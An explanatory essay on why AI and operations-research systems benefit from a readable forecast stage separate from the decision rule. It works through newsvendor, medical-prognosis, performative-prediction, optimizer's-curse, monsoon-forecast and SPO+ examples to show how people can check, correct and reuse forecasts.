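# Keeping Prediction Separate from Decision in AI Systems So That People Can Check and Correct the Forecasts

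## What it means to separate prediction from decision

Separating prediction from decision means giving the two jobs to different parts of a system that has to act under uncertainty. One part produces a forecast, which is a statement, usually with a number or a probability, about a quantity that people can later compare with what happened. Another part, the decision rule, takes the forecast and an objective and returns an action. For example, a grocery chain first forecasts how much milk customers will want tomorrow, then uses the forecast and the costs of running out and of spoilage to decide how much to order.

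The chain could instead train a single model that takes in the sales history, the weather and the calendar and outputs an order. Its orders may well be better. But the model need not contain a sales forecast, so the chain may have no forecast to compare with actual sales, and a manager may be able to overrule only the order.

Making a forecast first and then basing a decision on it is the older approach, and *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as still dominant in many applications. Neural networks have made it practical to produce decisions directly instead. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) reports that JD.com has used a system that makes stock decisions this way, Alibaba has moved towards such systems, and Amazon has run successful experiments with one. The argument for keeping a separate forecast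 is mostly about oversight affordances, which are design features that let a person inspect, correct or stop the system.

### From input to action

Write x for what the system observes, y for the unknown quantity, f for the forecaster, d for the decision rule, and C(a, y) for the cost of action a once y is known. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers, draws the chain in nearly this form:

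```
x  →  f(x)  →  d(f(x))  →  C(d(f(x)), y)
```

Four definitions follow from it.

```
two-stage training:         choose f to minimise the average of (f(x) − y)²
decision-focused learning:  choose f to minimise the average of C(d(f(x)), y)
end-to-end policy:          choose p to minimise the average of C(p(x), y)
regret of a forecast ŷ:     C(d(ŷ), y) − C(d(y), y)
```

In two-stage training, engineers train the forecaster only for accuracy, usually measured by squared error, and then feed its forecasts to a separate decision rule. In decision-focused learning, they keep both the forecaster and the decision rule but train the forecaster to improve the decisions its forecasts lead to. An end-to-end policy maps inputs directly to actions and does not have to produce a forecast. Regret is the value lost by acting on a forecast instead of the true quantities.

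A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small packing problem. A bag has room for one of two items, A, which is worth 2.5, and B, which is worth 3. A forecast of 1 for A and 9 for B is badly wrong, but it selects B, so the regret (the value lost by choosing the worse item) is zero. A forecast of 2.8 for A and 2.7 for B misses each value by only 0.3, but it selects A and loses 0.5. A perfect forecast always gives zero regret, but zero regret is not evidence that the forecast was close to the truth, which matters to anyone who wants to read the forecast as well as profit from it.

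Published work uses these terms inconsistently. Mandi and colleagues use "predict-then-optimize" for the whole problem, however the forecaster is trained, while other writers reserve it for two-stage training. "End-to-end" is more confusing because it covers both policies with no forecast and systems with an intermediate forecast whose parts are all trained together, so a reader can't tell from the label whether a system has a forecast to check.

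### Three things called separation

People mean at least three different things when they call prediction and decision separate:

- separate training, where engineers fit the forecaster without reference to the decision;
- a readable forecast, where the parts pass between them a quantity with a plain meaning, which a person could look up and compare with events;
- a human decision, where the system stops at the forecast and a person reads it and chooses.

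A system can have any one of these without the others. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a stock-allocation system that has a readable forecast but no separate training. The system sets how much stock to move from large regional warehouses to small local ones. One module forecasts sales, the next turns the forecasts into target and safety stock levels, and a simulator plays out the following days. Training minimises a weighted sum of the simulated operating cost, the error of the sales forecasts and a penalty for safety-stock violations, so the forecasts are trained only partly for accuracy. When a stock target looks wrong, staff can look up the sales forecast used to set it.

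An earlier JD.com system also produced both a sales forecast and a stock decision, but its stock module did not use the forecast. The two modules shared parameters. People could read and score the forecast, but replacing it with a better number would not have changed the stock decision. Correcting a forecast can change a system's action only if the system uses the forecast to choose that action.

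A driving system can separate prediction from decision only partly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components exchange learned embeddings (long vectors of numbers with no fixed meaning) and train together from end to end. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which the company uses for safety checks while the car drives. A separate onboard layer then verifies the planned trajectories. These outputs give people plenty to inspect, but editing the list of objects would not change the embeddings that the model passes alongside it.

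Engineers can just as easily train a predictor separately without making its forecasts readable. For example, an engineer can train a network to predict the next few seconds of video, freeze it, and feed its internal activations to a controller that another team trains. Neither team fits the predictor to the controller's goals, but the controller receives a vector that no one can check against what happens. A person can also make the final decision without separate training or a readable forecast, as when a buyer approves or rejects the order quantity from an end-to-end policy and sees only the recommendation.

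A system can also output a readable number that is not a forecast. *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (Liao, Peng and Rong, 2026) presents an ordering system in which the network outputs a target stock level for the moment the delivery arrives, and explicit arithmetic turns that target into an order. A manager can read the target, but no later event will show whether it was true or false, because it combines expected demand with the costs of running out and of throwing food away.

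### What an overseer gains

With a readable forecast on the path to the action, an overseer can do four things that a bare action does not allow.

People can check forecasts by scoring them against events. For probabilities, the usual check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that if forecasts are calibrated, no rule for turning them into actions does better on average than treating them as correct, whatever the payoffs. This guarantee covers only rules that use the forecast and nothing else. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. A forecaster that gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

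When prediction is separate from decision, a manager can correct a single forecast. If she knows that the city has cancelled tomorrow's street festival, she can replace the demand forecast for nearby shops, and the decision rule recomputes their orders with its usual costs and constraints. With an end-to-end policy, she can only override the orders and has to weigh the costs again herself.

She can also change the objective without retraining. The theory of omniprediction formalizes this. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proposed training a single predictor that people could later use for many different loss functions without going back to the data. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, state the requirement for yes-or-no outcomes. For every loss function in some broad class, choosing the action that would be best if the predicted probability were correct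 must give an average loss at most a small margin ε above that of the best model in a comparison class, even though the best model may be different for each loss function.

The true probabilities would meet the requirement for every loss, but a learner can rarely recover them. An earlier procedure needed a number of samples that grew as 1/ε¹⁰, compared with 1/ε² for training on one loss. Okoroafor and colleagues reduced the number of samples to roughly what a single loss needs. For yes-or-no outcomes, then, leaving the choice of loss open requires little extra data, at least when predictions are judged against the comparison class.

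Finally, she can tell a wrong forecast from a wrong priority. This is the least obvious of the four gains, and a small calculation makes it clearer.

### One order, several explanations

A shop must order stock for one period before it knows demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. The shop forecasts demand as a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Each unit of unmet demand costs it 3 and each leftover unit costs it 1.

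Suppose the shop is about to order q units and considers one more. The extra unit saves 3 if demand exceeds q and wastes 1 if it does not, so it lowers the expected cost as long as 3 × P(demand > q) is larger than 1 × P(demand ≤ q). The two are equal when P(demand ≤ q) = 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the best order is the 75th percentile of demand. In a normal distribution, that is about 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, or about 100 + 0.674 × 20 = 113.5 units.

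If a shop forecasts a mean of 113.5 and regards the two costs as equal, its best order is the 50th percentile, which is the mean, so it also orders 113.5. The same formula gives any number of other combinations of forecast and costs that lead to this order.

| Mean demand | Standard deviation | Shortage cost | Leftover cost | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 113.5 |
| 113.5 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 113.5 |
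| 100 | 40 | 1.72 | 1 | 113.5 |
| 120 | 20 | 1 | 1.69 | 113.5 |

An auditor cannot tell from the order alone which forecast or which priority produced it. Suppose the two shops place identical orders and both have stock left over in three periods out of four. The shop with a mean of 100 and costs of 3 and 1 should expect this, because it chose to order the 75th percentile. The shop with equal costs should have leftovers only half the time, so its forecast is too high and needs correcting.

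A written forecast can also be reused when priorities change. If the shortage cost rises from 3 to 9, the rule sets the order at the 90th percentile of the same forecast, or about 125.6. This works only because the forecast includes the spread of demand as well as the mean of 100.

One objection to the example is that a company usually knows its own costs, because its engineers wrote them into the training objective. That helps, but the trained policy may not reflect those costs. It does not help when nobody wrote the objective down, for instance when a model learns by imitating people.

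Watching many more decisions would not by itself settle the matter. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that even an observer who knows an agent's entire policy and its environment cannot tell which goal and planning method produced the policy, because every goal is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planning method. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this. An agent that always chooses the best action for its goal behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for it, and the two descriptions are about equally long. The unknowns in the paper are goals and planning methods rather than costs and demand, but the difficulty has the same form.

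Researchers can sometimes recover the unstated forecast behind a decision by adding assumptions. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial without recording the probability that they will fail to appear in court. He proves that without further assumptions, any pattern of release decisions is consistent with accurate predictions plus some set of preferences or private information. He then assumes that certain facts about a defendant, such as past misconduct before trial, affect a judge's prediction but not her preferences, and uses the nearly random assignment of cases to put bounds on what detained defendants would have done if released. Under these assumptions, he finds that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. A record of each judge's stated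 probabilities would have made much of this analysis unnecessary, provided that the judges acted on them.

Other people may also want the forecast for their own purposes. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices. She wants to combine his forecast with her own priorities. She isn't interested in whether he will buy a house, and his purchases would be a poor substitute for the forecast.

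### The trade-off

Separating prediction from decision may lead to worse decisions. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* acknowledges that forecasting first is simple and modular, but argues that a forecaster trained to minimize squared error is not trained to minimize the user's losses from the resulting decisions. A system trained directly on those losses avoids this mismatch, and an end-to-end policy can also use patterns in the data that a forecast of a named quantity would leave out.

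The evidence is mixed. Liao and colleagues compared three ways of ordering perishable goods, using a beverage company's data and a range of simulated settings. Their end-to-end system with the readable stock target had the lowest cost throughout. A two-stage system with an established ordering rule usually came second, ahead of the end-to-end network with no built-in structure.

Makers of self-driving cars disagree about whether to separate prediction from decision. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, while Waymo says it tried purely end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios points out that Waymo is not neutral, since strict safety standards favour the company with the longest testing record.

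Requiring an AI system to produce a forecast that people can read, score and replace may reduce its performance. Without such a forecast, though, its designers may be unable to find out why the system acts as it does. The size of either loss depends on what the system forecasts, how its engineers train it, and whether anyone uses the forecast.

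## Choosing what to forecast

The builder of a separate forecaster first has to decide what it should forecast. It can forecast the state of the world, such as tomorrow's demand for milk, or the outcome of each available action, such as a patient's chance of surviving with and without a treatment. The choice determines which forecasts people can check later, and a poor choice can do harm even when the forecasts are accurate.

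### States and outcomes

```
state forecast:               P(y | x)
action-conditional forecast:  P(y_a | x), for each action a
```

As before, x is what the system observes. The symbol y_a stands for the outcome that would follow if the system took action a.

A state forecast is enough when the decision does not change the quantity being forecast and the result of every action can be calculated from that quantity. Both conditions hold for the newsvendor shop, because customers want the same amount of milk however much the shop orders, and once demand is known, simple arithmetic gives the cost of each order. Neither holds when a doctor chooses a treatment. The treatment is meant to change the patient's survival, and no formula gives its effect on a particular patient, so the system has to forecast that effect.

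Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, borrow a similar distinction from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Predicting rain does not make it rain, but a widely reported forecast that oil will rise by $20 can set off buying that pushes the price up further. Intensive care forecasts are like the oil forecast, because doctors use them to change what happens.

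An overseer can usually score a state forecast whatever action the system took. A shop that forecasts demand daily can score each day's forecast, except when it sells out and sees only its sales, not how much more customers wanted. An action-conditional forecast can be scored only if the system took that action. If a hospital admits a patient, nobody will ever learn whether she would have survived at home. The decision depends on the predicted difference between the two outcomes, but no one can observe the actual difference for any patient. Comparing groups of patients can help, but only if the groups were alike to begin with. Random assignment makes them alike on average, which can't be assumed when doctors choose treatments to suit each patient.

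### The pneumonia model

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's models was a set of readable rules. According to one rule, patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

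The pattern was real. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the model would have sent these patients home without the care that had been keeping them alive.

Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die when given intensive care and 25% would die if sent home. The model forecasts 5% for these patients, which is below the 11% death rate for all patients, so the hospital sends them home and 25% die. Testing the model on past records would not reveal the problem, because 5% is the correct forecast for patients who get intensive care. The model forecasts how many die under the care that hospitals used to give, but the hospital needs to know how many would die at home.

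The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (AUC here is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to one who survives.) The team chose logistic regression anyway. The researchers could have corrected what the networks had learned about asthma, but they had no way to see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death.

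Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model shows each feature's effect as a graph, and its AUC was slightly higher than logistic regression's. It repeated the asthma pattern and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk about the work, suggests that the original networks had also learned the chest pain pattern, and that nobody noticed because the rule-based model had no rule for it.

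An expert can delete or redraw the asthma graph. But records of patients in intensive care don't show how many of them would have died at home, so the expert has to supply that number.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

When people act on a forecast, they may change the outcome used to score it, an effect researchers call performative prediction. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked. The effect is common, but it requires someone to act on the forecast, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) overstates it by arguing that it occurs whenever a prediction concerns people.

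*Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the two main definitions. Here, θ denotes the forecaster's parameters and D(θ) denotes the data that arise once people use that forecaster.

```
performatively optimal:  θ has the smallest average loss when each
                         forecaster is scored on its own data, D(θ)
performatively stable:   no other forecaster would have a smaller
                         average loss on the data D(θ) that θ produced
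```

An overseer with only the records can check stability but not optimality, because, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains, optimality involves a comparison with the data another forecaster would have produced.

Neither property means that the forecast did any good. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the figure is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank and it fails with probability 5%. If the figure is 50% or more, they withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are both stable and calibrated. When an event has probability p and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. The 99% forecast is therefore performatively optimal, even though publishing it makes the bank almost certain to fail. Rewarding a forecaster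 for accuracy on outcomes it helps bring about would favour publishing that forecast.

Retraining on new data does not solve this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which methods that search for a stable forecaster settle on the one with the largest loss on the data its own forecasts produce. Testing does not solve it either, because a good score is no evidence that a forecast did not influence the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes while making predictions that efficient statistical tests cannot distinguish from the true outcomes.

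A forecaster can avoid the difficulty by forecasting the outcome of each action, if the forecast affects the world only through the action chosen. The bank forecast affects depositors directly, so its forecaster would have to treat publication as another action and forecast what happens with and without it.

### Accurate forecasts and worse outcomes

In medicine, a forecast can make itself come true and leave patients worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds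 treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

In an invented example of this result, half of the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises survival from 30% to 50% in the first group and does not change it in the second.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Average survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
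| Treat only if the forecast is above 60% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

Fewer patients survive, yet the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, because the policy widened the survival gap between patients with good and poor forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps all patients, or at least harms none, and doctors reserve it for those with good forecasts, the AUC, which measures this separation, cannot fall. A rise reflects harm to patients with poor forecasts if the hospital used to treat everyone, but benefit to those with good forecasts if it used to treat no one. The proofs cover a simple case in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the old policy treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful models of this kind appeared even without extreme treatment effects.

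Calibration would reveal a change in this example, since the model forecast 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients survived. But successful models lose their calibration too. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and prevent the drop, the model's risk estimate looks too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, because either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom they had no effect. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that users can do no better than treat calibrated forecasts as correct, because that result assumes that the user's action doesn't change the outcome.

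Retraining can make the harm permanent. In another hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for certain stem-cell transplant patients, so the hospital does not offer them ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model estimates a 0% chance for such patients. Some effects never show up in outcome data. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) includes cases in which a forecast changes how the outcome comes about but not the outcome itself, as when a patient who would have died anyway dies because doctors stopped treatment.

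### Remedies and their limits

Both medical papers recommend forecasting the outcome under each treatment. Researchers can train a model to do this on data from randomized trials, or on ordinary records if they assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Even then, the records must include enough patients who received each treatment, and few of the pneumonia patients with asthma stayed at home.

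Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster-randomized trial as the best test of a deployed model. Researchers give the model to some doctors or hospitals but not others, then compare how their patients fare. The trial measures whether using the model improves outcomes, which is what people care about. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials can take years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed.

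A trial's design can also affect how people use the forecasts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a study in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore scores that she sees half the time but use them if she had them for everyone. The study would then underestimate the effect of full adoption.

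An easier measure is for a hospital to monitor patient outcomes instead of accuracy, although outcomes may also change for other reasons. Another, which *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests, is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but this leaves less data to learn from. Both are better than nothing, but neither shows what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment.

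### Why the chosen option disappoints

When a system forecasts the outcome of every action, its forecast for the action it chooses tends to be too favourable, even if each forecast is right on average. This is because the decision rule picks the action with the best forecast, and a forecast is more likely to be the best if its error is favourable. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name.

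Suppose ten options all have the same true value μ. The forecast for option i is μ + σzᵢ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and the zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The system picks the highest forecast, so the error of the chosen forecast is σ times the largest of the ten draws. The largest draw is at most v only if all ten are. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and φ for its density, this gives:

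```
P(largest ≤ v)      =  Φ(v)¹⁰
density of largest  =  10 · Φ(v)⁹ · φ(v)
mean of largest     =  ∫ v · 10 · Φ(v)⁹ · φ(v) dv  ≈  1.54
```

On average, the chosen option's forecast is too high by about 1.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 when there are two options and 1.03 when there are four.

Even when the options are not equally good, the chosen option's forecast error (forecast minus true value) averages zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's forecast is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error is at least as large. The truly best option's error averages zero because nobody selected that option by looking at the forecasts.

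The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better. With three options, the average excess is 0.85 standard deviations if they are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper. The original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. The effect is also smaller when the forecasts share errors. If several plans for an oil field rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds, a mistake in that estimate raises or lowers all the forecasts together, so it favours none of the plans.

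An overseer who scores only the forecasts for chosen actions will find them too optimistic and may blame a forecaster that has no bias. Planners that search over a learned model are especially prone to this problem, because they may compare thousands of possible plans. Forecasts of demand don't have it, since the shop scores them every day no matter how much it orders.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but does not necessarily make the choice bad. That is true when all the forecasts are equally uncertain, but otherwise the choice can suffer too. Suppose that true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Option A has a forecast of 2 with an error of 1, and option B has a forecast of 1.5 with an error of 0.5. The standard Bayesian correction multiplies each forecast by 1/(1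 + error²), which gives 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so B is the better choice. The correction removes the curse if the assumed spread of true values is right, but Ben-Haim objects that people often have no good source for that spread.

### One forecast for many users

When people's actions do not affect what is being forecast, a single forecast can help users who want different things. In 2025 an Indian government program sent forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why the forecasts gave probabilities instead of advice.

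A farmer who plants after the first rains can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. Suppose she gains G by planting early if the rains continue and loses L if they stop. If p is the probability that they stop, she should plant when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which means p is below G/(G + L). This threshold is 20% for a farmer who could lose four times what she could gain, and 50% for one whose possible loss and gain are equal. When p is 30%, the first farmer should wait and the second should plant, so giving both the same advice would be wrong for one of them. Aitken and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are calibrated, every farmer does at least as well on average with them as with a yes-or-no message based on them.

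Farmers also have knowledge of their own, and some will trust a forecast even if it is worse than their own judgement. In one area, historical dates alone gave a 9% chance of the monsoon starting in the week after June 26, but a farmer who can see that the rains have not yet come should put it at 42%. Beyond one week ahead, the AI weather models alone did not reliably beat a statistical model that took the rains' absence so far into account, so the team combined the two.

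### The values in a target

Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that developers make value judgements even when their system only describes the world, because they choose what to represent, how to measure it and which data to use. Users who rely on such a system may make decisions that reflect values they never endorsed.

Aitken and colleagues forecast the start of the monsoon, which they define as the first wet spell with enough rain over five days, provided that no ten-day period with less than 5 mm of rain follows within 30 days. This definition includes a judgement about which dry spells matter, and a farmer with irrigation or drought-tolerant seed might define the start differently. The team also excluded early rains after learning from focus groups that farmers did not generally think of rain in April or May as part of the monsoon. Forecasting daily rainfall would leave more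 of these judgements to farmers, but few could use 30 daily probabilities to choose a planting date.

Zeiser's argument refutes the claim that forecasts are free of values, but it is a weaker objection to sharing them. If farmers know the definition of the outcome being forecast, those who accept it can still apply different thresholds, and those who reject it can say what they would change. The values inside an end-to-end policy are much harder to find.

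### When other people respond

Aitken and colleagues assume that one farmer's choice does not affect another's payoff. If many farmers planted the same crop because of the same forecast, the crop's price might fall, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* that in some games against opponents, a player does better with a less accurate forecast, and that in some games even a perfect forecast is not the best one to have. In the games they study, the player has to forecast something the opponents can already see. For example, a ranger plans patrols from a forecast of where elephants are, while poachers know where they are.

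This can happen in a textbook model of competition. Firms A and B sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. B knows the 12, which measures demand, but A has to forecast it. A produces a third of its forecast, which is the standard equilibrium quantity, and B then chooses its most profitable output in response. If A forecasts correctly, each firm produces 4, the price is 4 and A earns 16. If A wrongly forecasts 18, it produces 6, B cuts back to 3, the price is 3 and A earns 18.

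Changing the decision rule is a better solution. If A's rule anticipated B's response, A would choose 6 and earn 18 from the correct forecast, and its managers would still have a forecast they could trust. This does not remove the whole problem, because even a player who anticipates the response may do better with the less accurate of two imperfect forecasts. In tests on wildlife and infrastructure protection, Handina and colleagues got better results by training predictors for payoff rather than accuracy.

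### Testing a target

Before training a forecaster, a designer can put four questions to each proposed target.

- **Will people be able to observe it later?** The designer should name the record that will settle each forecast and the date when it will be available.
- **Would a different forecast change the decision?** Aitken and colleagues suggest checking whether users do change their decisions, because profits in a single season depend too much on that season's weather.
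- **Can people read it?** Two people with the same definition and the same records should agree on what happened.
- **Would a different action change the answer?** If so, the system needs a separate forecast for each action.

| Target | Observable later | Relevant | Readable | Defined for each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's demand for milk | Yes, unless the shop sells out | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
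| Death from pneumonia under past care | Yes | Only if care stays the same | Yes | No, but it should be |
| Death from pneumonia at home, and in hospital | Only for the care given | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start of the monsoon | Yes, about 30 days afterwards | Yes, for planting | Yes, with its definition | Not needed |
| A network's internal vector | No | Possibly | No | Depends on the network |

A set of targets can pass these questions and still leave out something the decision needs, which becomes important once people start correcting forecasts. Forecasts for each action can never fully pass the first question, so a designer who needs them should plan from the start how to learn about the actions the system rejects, for example by choosing at random when two actions look about equally good.

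## Training for the decision and what it does to the forecast

A model trained with decision-focused learning may output "travel times" or "prices" that lead to excellent decisions but are far from any real travel time or price.

### The decision loss

Most of the theory covers decisions whose cost is linear in the unknown quantities, such as choosing a route for a van. Let c be the list of true costs, one for each route, and ĉ the forecast of them. Let w be the decision, so that w = (1, 0) means taking route A and w = (0, 1) means taking route B. The product c·w is then the cost of the chosen route. Write w*(ĉ) for the route that is cheapest according to ĉ. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed scoring a forecast by its regret, which for linear costs is:

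```
decision loss  =  c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)
```

Researchers often call this the SPO loss, after the initials of the paper's title.

An example in Liu's tutorial shows how training on this loss differs from training for accuracy. One route always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature x, such as the weather. A straight line fitted by least squares follows the costs closely but crosses 1 at about x = 4, although the cheaper route changes at about x = 1. Another line fits the costs much worse but crosses 1 in the right place, so it leads to nearly optimal choices. Neither line can match the true relationship, which is curved. Decision-focused learning tends to help most when the model is misspecified in this way, and it then makes what Elmachtoub and Grigas call "better" wrong predictions.

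### Why the gradient is usually zero

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, fails for the decision loss. Engineers using it calculate how the loss would change if each forecast moved slightly, then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

Suppose the true cost is 10 for route A and 12 for route B. If the forecast for A is lower than the forecast for B, the van takes A and the loss is 0. If it is higher, the van takes B and the loss is 2. When the forecast is 12.1 for A and 12.0 for B, the van takes B. Lowering the forecast for A to 12.09 does not change the route, so the loss stays at 2 and the gradient is zero, even though lowering it to 11.9 would remove the loss. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, explain that whenever the decision jumps between separate options, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at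 the jumps.

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replaced the decision loss with a similar function that has a slope, which they call SPO+. For costs, the function and its gradient (strictly a subgradient, because the function has corners) are:

```
SPO+(ĉ, c)  =  2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c) − min over w of (2ĉ − c)·w
gradient    =  2 [ w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c) ]
```

The gradient compares the best decision for the true costs, c, with the best decision for 2ĉ − c, which equals the true costs plus twice the forecast error. Doubling the error means that a forecast that nearly leads to the wrong decision is penalized as if it did.

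For the forecast (12.1, 12.0), 2ĉ − c is (14.2, 12.0), so the best route at those costs is B. The SPO+ loss is 24.2 − 10 − 12 = 2.2, and the gradient is 2[(1, 0) − (0, 1)] = (2, −2). A gradient descent step of size 0.1 therefore lowers the forecast for A and raises it for B, giving (11.9, 12.2), so the van now takes A.

The two losses are easier to compare in terms of d, the forecast for B minus the forecast for A:

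```
decision loss  =  2 if d < 0,  0 if d > 0
SPO+ loss      =  2 − 2d if d < 1,  0 if d ≥ 1
```

The SPO+ loss is never below the decision loss, and it falls as the forecast gap grows until that gap reaches 1, half the true gap of 2. Each training step requires solving the decision problem once more, with costs set to 2ĉ − c. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes the decision loss if the data distribution is fully known and the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean.

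Perturbed optimizers are another way to obtain a useful gradient. They add random noise to the forecast, solve the decision problem for each noisy version and average the decisions, so that the result changes smoothly with the forecast. Spitzer and Sanson (2026), in *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, point out that the forecast costs can grow or shrink during training while the noise stays the same size. If the costs become much larger than the noise, the noise no longer changes any decision and the gradient disappears. If they become much smaller, the noise alone determines the decision. Spitzer and Sanson control the size of the forecast costs to make training work, without aiming to make the costs readable.

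### Very different forecasts with the same loss

Like regret, the SPO+ loss can be zero for a forecast that is far from the truth. With true costs of (10, 12), compare three forecasts:

| Forecast for A and B | Total squared error | Route taken | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 12) | 0 | A | 0 | 0 |
| (50, 90) | 7,684 | A | 0 | 0 |
| (12.1, 12.0) | 4.41 | B | 2 | 2.2 |

Judged by either loss, (50, 90) is a perfect forecast. Training that reached it would stop there.

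Real costs vary from day to day, which partly constrains the forecast. Suppose the extra cost of route B on a given day, g, varies symmetrically around 2 and is sometimes negative. For a positive forecast gap d, each day with g above 2d pushes d up, each day with g below 0 pushes it down by the same amount, and other days have no effect. The two balance when g is above 2d as often as it is below 0. By symmetry, g is above 4 as often as it is below 0, so 2d = 4 and d = 2, which is the correct average gap. But if B is never the cheaper route, nothing pushes d down, and training can settle on any sufficiently large d.

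Even when the data determine the gap between the two routes, they do not determine the level of the forecasts. The forecasts (10, 12) and (110, 112) have the same loss every day, because the van always takes exactly one route and an equal error on both cannot change which has the lower forecast.

The decision loss does not determine the scale of a forecast either. Wan and Liu show that the loss stays the same when all the forecast costs are multiplied by the same positive number. They therefore train a model only on the proportions between costs. This training is orders of magnitude faster because it doesn't require solving any decision problems. Their method rescales each training target to length 1, so the costs (10, 12) become about (0.64, 0.77). People can use these numbers to choose a route, but they can't compare them with a fuel bill without a separate forecast of the overall size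 of the costs.

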